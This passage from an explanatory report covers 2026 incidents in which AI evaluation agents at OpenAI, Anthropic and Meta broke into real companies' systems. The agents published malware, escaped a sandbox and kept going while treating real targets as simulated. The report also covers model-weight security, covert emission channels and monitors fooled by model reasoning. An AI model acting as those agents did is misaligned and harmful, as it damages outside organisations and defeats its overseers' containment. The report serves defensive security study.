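OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, reported that the company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. All three involved test environments run by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's study of model weights.

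Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so it did not have to break out of anything. In one incident, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, it stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

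In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January and was recorded in transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. OpenAI's incident came to light quickly by comparison, partly because Hugging Face detected it. Anthropic had records of its incidents all along, but nobody reviewed the relevant ones for months.

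Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. By September it thought the models had been reckless and too ready to believe that the real internet was a simulation. Its researchers reran the most worrying case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

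Meta disclosed much less. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reported in early August that one of Meta's models had hacked another company after a testing partner mistakenly gave it internet access. The partner was again Irregular. Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing* quotes an Irregular spokesperson, who called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed and denied that there was any sandbox escape. If it was the same issue, one supplier's mistake caused a common-cause failure that defeated containment at two competing developers.

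### Bad management or new capabilities?

In some respects, the OpenAI incident looks like an ordinary failure of governance. In *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler concludes from it that companies should understand what their agents can reach, control the agents' credentials and monitor outgoing traffic. Any competent security team could have given the same advice twenty years ago. OpenAI had let many agents share a credential, and it had not acted on what its staff saw in May and June. It already had software that monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but that estimate may be generous because the company has expanded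 its monitoring with this incident in mind.

The incidents at Anthropic and Meta support this reading, because the barrier there was open. But bad management does not explain how OpenAI's agents found further unknown flaws in a service that engineers had just repaired and got through it within about a day. Nor does it explain how hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated divided up the work and built on each other's discoveries. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

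Better management would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by stopping the tests on June 27 and keeping them stopped. But it would not have made the sandbox strong enough to contain the models. A company that fixed only its escalation procedures would still rely on staff to notice the next escape in time, and on July 19 the agents did a great deal in five and a half hours.

### What the companies changed

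OpenAI's main engineering reform follows its own call for overlapping, independent controls. High-risk code written by models must now run in virtual-machine sandboxes, with one layer of network isolation at the sandbox and a separate one in the wider cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach, so that those services no longer offer an easier way out.

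On July 19 the agents had administrator control of a whole cluster, so they might have been able to tamper with a barrier enforced at the cluster level. OpenAI says it has added controls to stop compromised services from changing their own network limits. This is the right goal, but there is no published test that outsiders can use to judge whether the controls achieve it.

OpenAI is also building tools that use its own models to regularly attack its research environments. One inspection is not enough, because several harmless-looking changes over a few weeks can together create a security gap. A failed attack is still weak evidence that an environment is secure, as Anderson's panel warned, but regular attacks should find many flaws before an agent under test does.

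OpenAI also promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The company now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's experience suggests some caution about this kind of monitoring. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its own incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A separate system that blocks dangerous actions as they happen caught it.

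In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision first. Testers should also confirm that each task can be solved, which might have removed much of the pressure on OpenAI's agents. Prompts should state that the model must not use the internet, rather than that it has no access.

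Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new controls add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. OpenAI told reporters that the controls were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident alone. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's next model, Astra, had also shown signs of reaching OpenAI's highest danger level for hacking. The message board had first appeared during reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, and the company's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on August 26.

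## Who may reach a dangerous model, and how is access enforced?

OpenAI moved the snapshots of its research model family into restricted storage only after the model had helped break into another company. Security engineers prefer to decide in advance who may use a model, who may copy it, and how the computers will block everyone else. Most use terms that RAND introduced in 2024 to discuss these decisions.

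### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

RAND (2024) drew on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The study defines five classes of attacker by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and suggests the security level (SL) a developer would need to stop each class. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

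| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur: one person, several days, $1,000 | Two proofs of identity at login, access only for relevant staff, a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | An opportunistic professional: one person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys, outside security tests |
| SL3 | A criminal group (ten people, several months, $1 million) or an insider | Central storage, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people for sensitive actions, two independent layers of security |
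| SL4 | A standard operation by a leading state: 100 people, a year, $10 million | Limits on output built into hardware, protection of the weights while chips are using them, four independent layers |
| SL5 | A leading state's top priority: 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

SL3 is the first of RAND's security levels to address insiders. A company at SL2 may be well protected against opportunistic hackers but have little defence against its own staff or a model that already has legitimate access. RAND put insiders in the same class as criminal groups because stopping either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

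A developer can't make up for a gap in one area by spending more in another. Guarding one copy of the weights closely achieves little if a researcher has left a second copy on an ordinary server. RAND lists such copies as a separate route of attack, and the snapshot that OpenAI overlooked until July 29 suggests that a company can easily lose track of one.

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but not the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses. RAND cautiously defined SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations, and said nobody could yet build one.

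They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, and others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggested easing the conflict by separating permission to use a model from permission to copy it. Hundreds of researchers could then send a model questions through a narrow interface without being able to copy the weights.

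### A standard for the highest level

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted detailed requirements for the top level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote this first draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with about 100 engineers and specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. Senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, although this does not mean they or their companies endorse the draft.

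The standard is mainly meant for a company close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. This makes isolation more practical, because the company gives up less by keeping the model on a network that can't serve the public.

The draft builds on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that many high-security organisations already follow. It adds requirements to 43 controls in 10 of the catalogue's families, such as access control and personnel security. NIST is also developing its own additions for AI, called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems.

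Thiergart and colleagues began with the measures that take years to put in place, so their draft leaves out many ordinary controls that SL5 would also need. A company can change its password rules in a week, but it can't quickly shield a finished building against radio signals, and chip makers have to include security features before they send a design for manufacture. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft divides its requirements into five streams.

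The company runs its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The most dangerous models are held in "weight enclaves" within this network. Only tested and digitally signed code may run in an enclave, interactive programming is banned, and hardware limits how much data can leave. Each enclave occupies a single site and has no direct network connection to the others, so staff have to carry large transfers on encrypted drives. This could make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

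Thiergart and colleagues call the wider network air-gapped, but it may include several sites joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that one manufacturer's mistake does not expose the traffic. They are unsure whether even this would keep out a leading state, and if it would not, the air gap would not either.

The rooms that house the models follow US intelligence agencies' building rules for places where secrets are handled. They have interlocking doors, no wireless devices and, wherever safety codes allow, no windows. The racks that run the most dangerous models need extra shielding, which cuts the power of escaping radio signals by a factor of ten billion. One reason for the shielding is that an advanced model might learn to send messages by varying its hardware's emissions, a covert channel of the kind Lampson described.

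The accelerators must protect the model's weights even from their host computer. Each chip must hold its own secret key, block the host from reading its memory, and run only signed code. Current products fall short because Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host's main processor for some of this protection, and commercial chip makers generally don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks.

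**Personnel.** Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels, depending on how close it comes to the weights. Applicants fill in a background form modelled on the US government's security clearance form. For the top two levels, the company also interviews applicants and their references, and it rescreens staff at the highest level every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues concede that a private company can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and that SL5 may require government help.

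**Supply chain.** The company inspects its hardware, investigates its suppliers, and checks incoming data for tampering. Outside data stays in a separate staging area until software has screened it, and people review what the software flags. Supply chain security is probably the weakest of the five streams, because no known method reliably detects data a skilled attacker has designed to corrupt a model.

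The draft also doesn't say how much data may leave an enclave each day, and it lets a company's own chief security officer certify the building. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification gives any meaningful assurance. Events in July 2026 suggest that it may not, since OpenAI had judged its own test environment "highly isolated".

### One request, step by step

The standard lists controls rather than a procedure, but together the controls imply roughly what would happen if a researcher asked to copy a model to another site.

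The researcher enters through a small vestibule, where the second door stays locked until the system has confirmed who they are by more than one method. The system then checks whether the researcher's job requires access to this model. Seniority isn't enough, so a chief executive who doesn't need the weights would not get them.

A second authorised person has to approve the copy, and at least one of the two must be a custodian, somebody at the highest sensitivity level. This rule comes from the handling of nuclear weapons, and it is stronger if computers enforce it. For example, the system can split a cryptographic key between the two people so that neither can unlock the weights alone.

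Before the chips at the second site can unlock the weights, each must produce a signed record of its identity and of the software it started with, a process called attestation. If somebody has altered that software, the record won't match and the chip won't receive the key. Staff then carry the weights across on an encrypted drive, because the two enclaves have no direct connection.

The system records each step in a log designed to reveal any later changes. An attempt to copy without a second approval, or an unexpected rise in outgoing data, would alert the security team, which could suspend the researcher's access while it investigated.

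A request to use the model is much simpler. The researcher types a question at a terminal in a secure room, the model runs inside the enclave, and only the answer comes out through the limited connection. The researcher never has the model file. Most staff would need only this kind of access.

These checks show that two authorised people agreed to a copy, but not that they had a good reason. A busy approver may accept whatever a trusted colleague asks for. NIST's notes suggest rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and warn that a two-person rule can be risky where safety depends on an immediate response. It therefore makes sense to require two people to approve copying a dangerous model, but to let one person pause it.

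### The model as an insider

In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), the standard's lead author, argued that developers should treat AI models as a new type of insider. The current draft describes a distinct insider threat from models that sabotage research or copy themselves out, but it leaves measures specific to misaligned models to later revisions.

Thiergart and colleagues justify the delay by saying that defences against hostile states already provide much of the protection needed against a dangerous model. This is fairly convincing for theft, because a limit on outgoing data works the same way whether a spy or the model is sending it. It is less convincing for sabotage, because a model used for research has legitimate access to the experiments it might spoil, and no barrier around the building will stop it from spoiling them.

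A model also has to run where its weights are, so it operates inside the enclave, closer to the weights than almost any employee. The draft's main solution is to have the model's actions take place outside the enclave. For example, when a model designs an experiment, the code runs in a confined outside environment with few privileges.

Several measures designed for employees work reasonably well for models. One is separation of duties, under which whoever writes a change to a system does not also approve it. A model should not review its own code, and neither should another copy of it, because copies tend to give in to the same pressures, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A person or a quite different model would be a better reviewer.

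Short-lived credentials also help. OpenAI's agents read many stored secrets on July 19, and a password that expires within minutes is of little use to an agent that finds it in an old file. The short expiry offers no protection if the agent uses the password at once or can request a new one.

Compartments limit each worker to the information needed for one project, and a company can apply the same limits to an agent. But people value AI assistants partly because they can search everything. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, warn that an internal assistant with broad access may reveal restricted information to staff who aren't cleared to see it. Such an assistant undoes the separation between compartments even if it has no bad intentions and nobody has attacked it.

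Vetting designed for people works poorly on models. A person's past is informative because people usually change slowly, so it is reasonable to wait 13 months before checking again. A developer may retrain a model many times in that period, and one snapshot's good behaviour is weaker evidence of how the next will behave. Deterrence by punishment doesn't carry over to models either, so the draft's confidentiality agreements and its restrictions on what top-level staff do after leaving have no equivalent for a model.

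Much of physical security also assumes that an insider has one body in one place. Guards can escort a visitor, and interlocking doors can stop two people from entering on one badge. These controls don't restrict a model, which has no body and may be running as a thousand copies. If an employee's account is active in two cities at once, the security team has good reason to suspect stolen credentials, but this activity is normal for a model.

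Developers can watch a model constantly, which they can't do with staff. Thiergart and colleagues worry that privacy laws in California and Illinois may prevent companies from monitoring employees as closely as SL5 would require. Those laws protect people, so a company can generally record everything an AI agent does with its tools.

### Why know-how is harder to guard than a file

A developer that protects its weights perfectly may still lose the knowledge of how to produce them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such insights halved the computing that language models needed to reach a given level of performance.

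A thief who takes a model's weights can use that model immediately. A thief who learns a technique instead needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use it, but can apply it to one new model after another. All those models would run on the thief's own computers, where the original developer's controls have no effect.

The weights of a leading model fill a terabyte or more and can sit on a few guarded servers, while an insight may take only a few sentences to explain and exists in code, slides, chat messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. They point out that an overheard phone call could have leaked the attention mechanism behind today's language models. Limits on outbound data work against the theft of weights, but they can't stop an insight that fits in a paragraph. This is a particular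 problem if a model is doing AI research, because any connection that can carry its answers can also carry its discoveries.

The study lists 44 ways to obtain insights. Six were not in RAND's earlier work, including looking over someone's shoulder, drawing employees out in conversation, and learning from people who have left the company. Experts thought that even amateurs could manage several, mainly because these methods depend on the defender's carelessness. The ratings come from only 20 participants, so they are best read as a guide to priorities.

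The participants worried most about human intelligence, meaning spying through people. Spies don't have to reveal themselves to the people they recruit, and RAND notes that they can invent a cause to suit the target. For example, they might tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast about a plan to slow it down. Background checks may not identify this employee, who might not be greedy, in debt or disloyal.

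Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five security levels for insights, in addition to the five for weights. Their central measure is to divide knowledge so that fewer people understand the whole. This is a small burden at the first two levels. At the top two, a company would put researchers in isolated facilities and restrict their travel and communication. They expect protecting insights to hurt productivity more than protecting weights does, because a company can lock up a file without changing how everyone works, but researchers need to discuss ideas.

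### Where developers stand, and what security costs

Developers do not usually publish their security level. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated from informal contact that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few might have had some SL4 measures, and some were well behind. This is one informed person's impression from more than a year ago, but no leading developer is likely to have reached SL5 since then, because suitable chips were still missing in March 2026 and the task force was aiming for 2028 at the earliest.

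More recently, the July incident showed that OpenAI had let many agents share a credential. RAND's security levels forbid employees to share accounts, even at SL1. That rule was written for people, so the sharing doesn't place the whole company below SL1, but it suggests that OpenAI had not extended some of its most basic rules for staff to its agents.

Published commitments were also modest in 2025. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI named no concrete security measures for comparable models. Either company may have gone further since. Nevo argues that competition will not produce enough security, because a company suffers only part of the harm from a theft and may fall behind if it spends heavily while its rivals don't. Nevo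 wants the US government to help build SL5 data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

There is much less evidence about how much security slows research. Thiergart said that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, that the strict compartments of secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much, and that few engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. The later draft makes some allowance for this by permitting secure offices in cities such as San Francisco and letting researchers try out new code fairly freely outside the enclaves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the drawbacks of their levels but give no figures. OpenAI's reported 20% increase in computing for some parts of training is one of the few figures available, but it doesn't measure the time people lose to approvals and locked rooms.

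How burdensome the access restrictions are depends heavily on what the company wants to do with the model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a facility that only runs finished models and could be built today from proven technology, including one-way data links. Its software is fixed and few people may enter. National security agencies might accept those limits, but AI researchers would find them very hard to work under because they constantly change their code. A developer could probably put a finished model in a secure facility years before it could do its research in one.

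### Published weights

All these access controls depend on the developer knowing where every copy is. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once its developer has published it, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Anyone with enough accelerators can run a published model without a second approver or a log, and can remove its safeguards.

Publication is also irreversible, whether or not the developer intended it. According to RAND, at least one leading model had leaked permanently by 2024, and possibly a second. The two came from Meta and the French company Mistral. A developer that deliberately publishes a model can no longer decide who may have it, so RAND recommends considering beforehand whether the risks justify keeping control.

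Published models also limit what a developer gains by guarding a secret one. If a company spends billions protecting a model with a dangerous ability, and someone else publishes an equally capable model six months later, the company has delayed the spread of that ability by six months. That delay may be well worth having if others use the time to prepare. Thiergart adds that rival states might try to sabotage the secret model even if they had no need to steal it, which is another reason to keep guarding it.

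Anyone who runs a copy of a published model still needs to confine it. For example, a hospital that downloads a public model and gives it access to patient records must decide which files the model may open, how long its credentials last, and who can stop it.

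## What do nuclear and biological facilities teach about guarding a hazard?

Writers on AI safety have borrowed several practices, including the two-person rule, from nuclear weapons, reactors and disease laboratories. Some of these practices depend on physical properties of uranium or viruses that software lacks, so it helps to know how each one works before applying it to AI.

### Nuclear weapons

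A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never explode otherwise. People in the field call this the "always/never" rule. The two requirements conflict because any lock that prevents an unauthorised explosion might also jam when a real order arrives.

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a US Department of Defense handbook, gives numerical limits for the chance of a premature nuclear explosion. Before a weapon receives the signals that enable it, that chance must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. In an accident such as a plane crash, the limit is one in a million.

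Nuclear weapon designers rely mainly on parts that keep the weapon safe without anyone acting. A barrier keeps stray electricity, such as lightning, away from the components that set off the weapon, and two independent switches called stronglinks control the way through. One responds only to a complex pattern of pulses that the weapon does not store, so a person has to enter it. The other responds only when the weapon's sensors detect the expected flight path. The weapon also contains weaklinks, which it needs in order to explode but which fail under less heat or force than the stronglinks do. A fire hot enough to destroy the stronglinks should therefore already have disabled the weapon.

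A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. It protects against people who have the weapon but no authority to use it, such as thieves or a rogue crew. Some weapons also destroy their own critical parts if somebody tampers with them.

Under the two-person rule, at least two screened people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Both must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Engineers can also build the rule into equipment. The Titan II missile launched only if two keys turned at the same time, and the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both, as Wellerstein notes in *Two-man rule* (2018).

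### Nuclear material

Plutonium and uranium pass through factories as powders, liquids and metal, so operators can't count them like warheads and keep accounts instead. An operator takes the opening stock, adds what arrived, subtracts what left, and compares the result with a measurement of what remains. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the books and take their own measurements. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount that might be enough for a bomb.

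Accounting for nuclear material can reveal a theft that every guard missed, although it doesn't identify the thief. Measurement error limits what it can detect. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its records could be off by 80 kilograms, ten times the amount needed for a bomb, even if nothing was stolen. Inspectors therefore add seals, cameras and more frequent checks.

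### Reactors

The IAEA's approach to reactor safety is defence in depth. Engineers introduced the idea in the 1960s and early 1970s and gradually extended it to five levels, according to *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017). The first level prevents faults through careful design and operation. At the second, instruments and operators catch faults and return the plant to normal. At the third, built-in safety systems, such as emergency cooling, control the accidents that designers foresaw. The fourth limits the damage from a severe accident, such as a melting core, and the fifth protects people outside the plant, for example by evacuating them. The IAEA wants each level to remain effective after an error or breakdown at an earlier level, and even after a combination of them at several earlier levels.

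Automatic shutdown takes the first urgent decision away from people. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If an instrument detects a dangerous reading or the power fails, the magnets release the rods and the chain reaction stops within seconds. But radioactive decay continues to produce heat, at first about 6% or 7% of full power, so the core still needs cooling. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake. The tsunami then flooded the backup generators, the cooling failed, and three cores melted.

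A safety device can itself cause an accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

### Laboratories and two escapes

Laboratories that handle germs use four biosafety levels. Each includes the precautions of the levels below it.

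| Level | Typical germs | Main precautions it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes not known to make healthy adults ill | Handwashing, basic protective clothing, a door that closes |
| 2 | Moderate hazards, such as salmonella | Restricted entry, specific training, ventilated cabinets for work that may create splashes or airborne droplets |
| 3 | Germs that can cause fatal disease through the air, such as tuberculosis | Cabinets for all open work, two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inwards |
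| 4 | Deadly germs, often with no vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus | Air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets, an isolated zone, a shower on leaving, decontamination of all waste |

Anthropic modelled the AI Safety Levels in its 2023 safety policy on biosafety levels. Biosafety levels suit germs because a laboratory usually knows which germ it has before work starts. A developer finds out what a new model can do only by training and testing it, and the tests may understate its abilities.

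In spring 2004, two researchers at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing caught SARS. The institute had used live virus in February and March, but neither researcher was known to have worked with it, according to the World Health Organization's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004). The outbreak infected at least nine people and killed one. It was the third of four laboratory-linked SARS outbreaks after July 2003 (Fleck, *SARS outbreak over, but concerns for lab safety remain*).

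Investigators suspected that the workers caught SARS from a batch of virus that staff had treated to inactivate it and then used in a general laboratory. All the infected workers had been in that laboratory around the time they would have been infected. Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons* reports that WHO wanted further checks on whether the treatment worked and could not fully rule out other causes.

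Foot-and-mouth disease, which infects cattle and other hoofed animals, broke out in Surrey, England, in August 2007. The strain came from nearby Pirbright, where a public research institute and a vaccine maker, Merial, shared a site. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, judged in *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007) that live virus could enter the site's drains and that contaminated water had probably leaked out. Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007) lists broken pipes, heavy rain and missing biosecurity measures as the combined cause. Control of people and vehicles was also poor, so vehicles could have carried contaminated mud off the site.

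The virus in the drains probably came from Merial, but Merial had met its obligation to treat its waste once before sending it to the institute for final treatment. The regulator could not say with certainty which organisation was responsible for the outbreak.

As far as investigators could tell, neither germ escaped by getting through a suit or a sealed cabinet. The Pirbright drains, like OpenAI's package service, had less protection than the confined spaces they served. The divided responsibility at Pirbright also resembles the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular over whether a test had internet access. The probable cause in Beijing suggests a different danger, which is that AI developers may test a model, declare it harmless, and move it to a system with fewer restrictions. If the test was wrong, everyone who handles the model afterwards will take too few precautions.

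### Can good management prevent disaster?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have accidents however well people run them. These technologies are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, so a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone understands it.

High-reliability theorists were more hopeful. They studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few disasters. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features they credit, including leaders who put safety first, independent backups, authority for the people closest to a problem, and learning from near misses.

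The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of US nuclear weapons, and his conclusions were closer to Perrow's. In *The limits of safety*, he argues that backups, discipline and trial-and-error learning had not made the arsenal safe. He found previously unknown near-accidents, and in a conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, he gives three general reasons for them. Extra safety devices often add hidden flaws that defeat several devices at once, tight coupling spreads failures, and people with careers and budgets to protect don't learn freely from mistakes. Still, Sagan thought the military had done better than anyone should reasonably have expected.

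Dulac and colleagues criticise both sides. They argue that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling by having controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake in time. It is therefore poor evidence that good management can make a tightly coupled system safe. But they also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because the only remedy he considered was redundancy, when engineers can often remove a hazard or simplify the system instead. In Alhindi's payment experiment, a small example from AI, replacing the agent that read email with a simple program stopped the fraudulent changes.

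AI developers don't much resemble the organisations that inspired high-reliability theory, whose staff knew almost everything technical about their work. The Space Shuttle may be a better comparison. Dulac and colleagues say it flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems, on a list of just over 4,000 critical components. But some high-reliability advice would have helped OpenAI, such as the maxim against treating an unusual event as a familiar, harmless one. Staff may have done that on June 27, when they let the ExploitGym run continue.

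Defenders of nuclear management point out that no weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. In 1980 a Titan II missile blew up in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, and threw its warhead clear, but the warhead did not detonate. Arms Control Wonk's *Why No Mushroom Clouds?* (2019) credits the warhead's safety features. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that the people in charge had nearly always been careful and that none of the incidents came very close to disaster. Chatham House, a London research institute, instead attributes survival partly to luck and to individuals who disobeyed protocol.

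Eighty years without an accidental nuclear explosion is evidence against a very high risk, but it doesn't prove that the risk was low. If the risk had been 1% a year, the world would still have had about a 45% chance of avoiding an explosion for that long. The 1980 accident at Damascus, Arkansas, where a missile exploded but its warhead didn't detonate, is good evidence for the particular safety devices in that warhead. AI developers can't point to a similarly clean record, because their models have already broken into other organisations' computers.

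### When more guards mean less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could backfire. Guards may leave the work to one another, managers who feel safer may take more risks, and each new guard might be a traitor. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi kept Sikh bodyguards after ordering a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists, and two of them assassinated her in 1984. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* uses the case to show how organisations with elite staff come to assume those staff are loyal.

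Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. In one of Sagan's models, a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each extra guard lowers everyone's chance by 15 percentage points. If one successful guard is enough, protection peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn instead assumed that each extra guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value. Protection then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly as more are added. If the reduction is only 5%, protection approaches 100% and stays there for any force of realistic size. Nobody had data to show which curve was right, so Bunn proposed collecting some from exercises in which mock attackers try to break in.

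Bunn also argued that a larger guard force copes better with traitors, because it has enough people for a two-person rule (Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule) and because one traitor among 20 guards matters less than one among five.

This second argument is weaker for AI. Developers increasingly use models to monitor other models, and a monitor needs access to what it watches, so it becomes another insider. Bunn assumed that the other 19 guards would be loyal, which is doubtful if all 20 are copies of one model. Mock attacks are a good way to find out how much each extra monitor helps.

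### Applying these practices to AI

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI is useful for almost everything, private companies build it, and software is hard to detect. Hatz answers that the comparison can be valuable even where AI and nuclear technology differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Physical barriers aside, the practices that govern people and connections carry over fairly well, while those that rely on the physics of the hazard mostly don't.

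Material accounting is the nuclear safeguard that most clearly fails to carry over to AI. Stealing plutonium reduces the stock, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged. A developer therefore has to record who opens the file and how much data leaves the building. Recovery also fails because weights can be copied. US guards must do whatever is necessary to recover a lost nuclear weapon, and recovering it takes it away from the thief, but seizing a stolen copy of a model does not show whether the thief made others. Taking inventory is still useful for tracking a developer's own copies, as OpenAI's overlooked snapshot showed.

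Detectors at a port may pick up smuggled nuclear material, but model weights give off no radiation, and a drive full of them looks like any other drive. Some researchers would rather track the specialised chips, which are physical objects from a few suppliers. Hatz reports that advocates of this approach acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology in its consequences but not its physics, and stresses how cheaply models spread after release.

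Governments developed nuclear weapons and kept control of them, whereas companies build AI to sell it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that more than 60 specialists who discussed the comparison in February 2026 doubted whether governance models based on the IAEA would suit AI. A coded lock works for a warhead because using the warhead is a rare, unmistakable event that a single authority can approve. A popular AI model answers requests all day, and nobody could approve each one. A lock makes more sense for rare actions, such as copying the model's weights or switching off its safeguards.

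"Never" is also harder to define for a product in constant use. Weapon designers can aim for a one-in-a-million risk because they know exactly which event they must prevent. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) point out in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that governments have yet to agree on acceptable levels of risk for AI.

Finally, an AI system may be able to plan. Uranium doesn't look for gaps in its containment and a virus mutates without any aim, but OpenAI's agents did look for gaps. Failure rates from reactors or laboratories would therefore make an AI sandbox look safer than it is. Nuclear guards are a better model because they prepare for intelligent opponents, although they have never had to guard a weapon that might help someone steal it.

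An AI's ability to plan also makes it harder to keep barriers independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether AI safety techniques would fail together. For instance, a model that can recognise when it is being tested might pass several different tests for that reason.

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) argues from the 1986 Chernobyl reactor explosion that adding safety devices to an inherently unsafe design is not enough, and that developers should build human values into a model throughout training instead of adding them at the end. The accident strongly supports the first point, because a flaw in the control rods' design made the emergency shutdown briefly raise the reactor's power. The second point is harder to act on. Nuclear engineers could design safer reactors because they understood the physics of the old ones, but AI developers don't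 yet have a comparable understanding of how training produces a model's behaviour.

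## What do power grids and chemical plants teach about barriers that fail?

Power grids, refineries and waterworks run on operational technology, the computers that sense and control physical equipment. Their engineers developed safety methods to guard against accidents. Since about 2010, several attacks have shown how well those methods work against people trying to defeat them.

### Zones and controlled links

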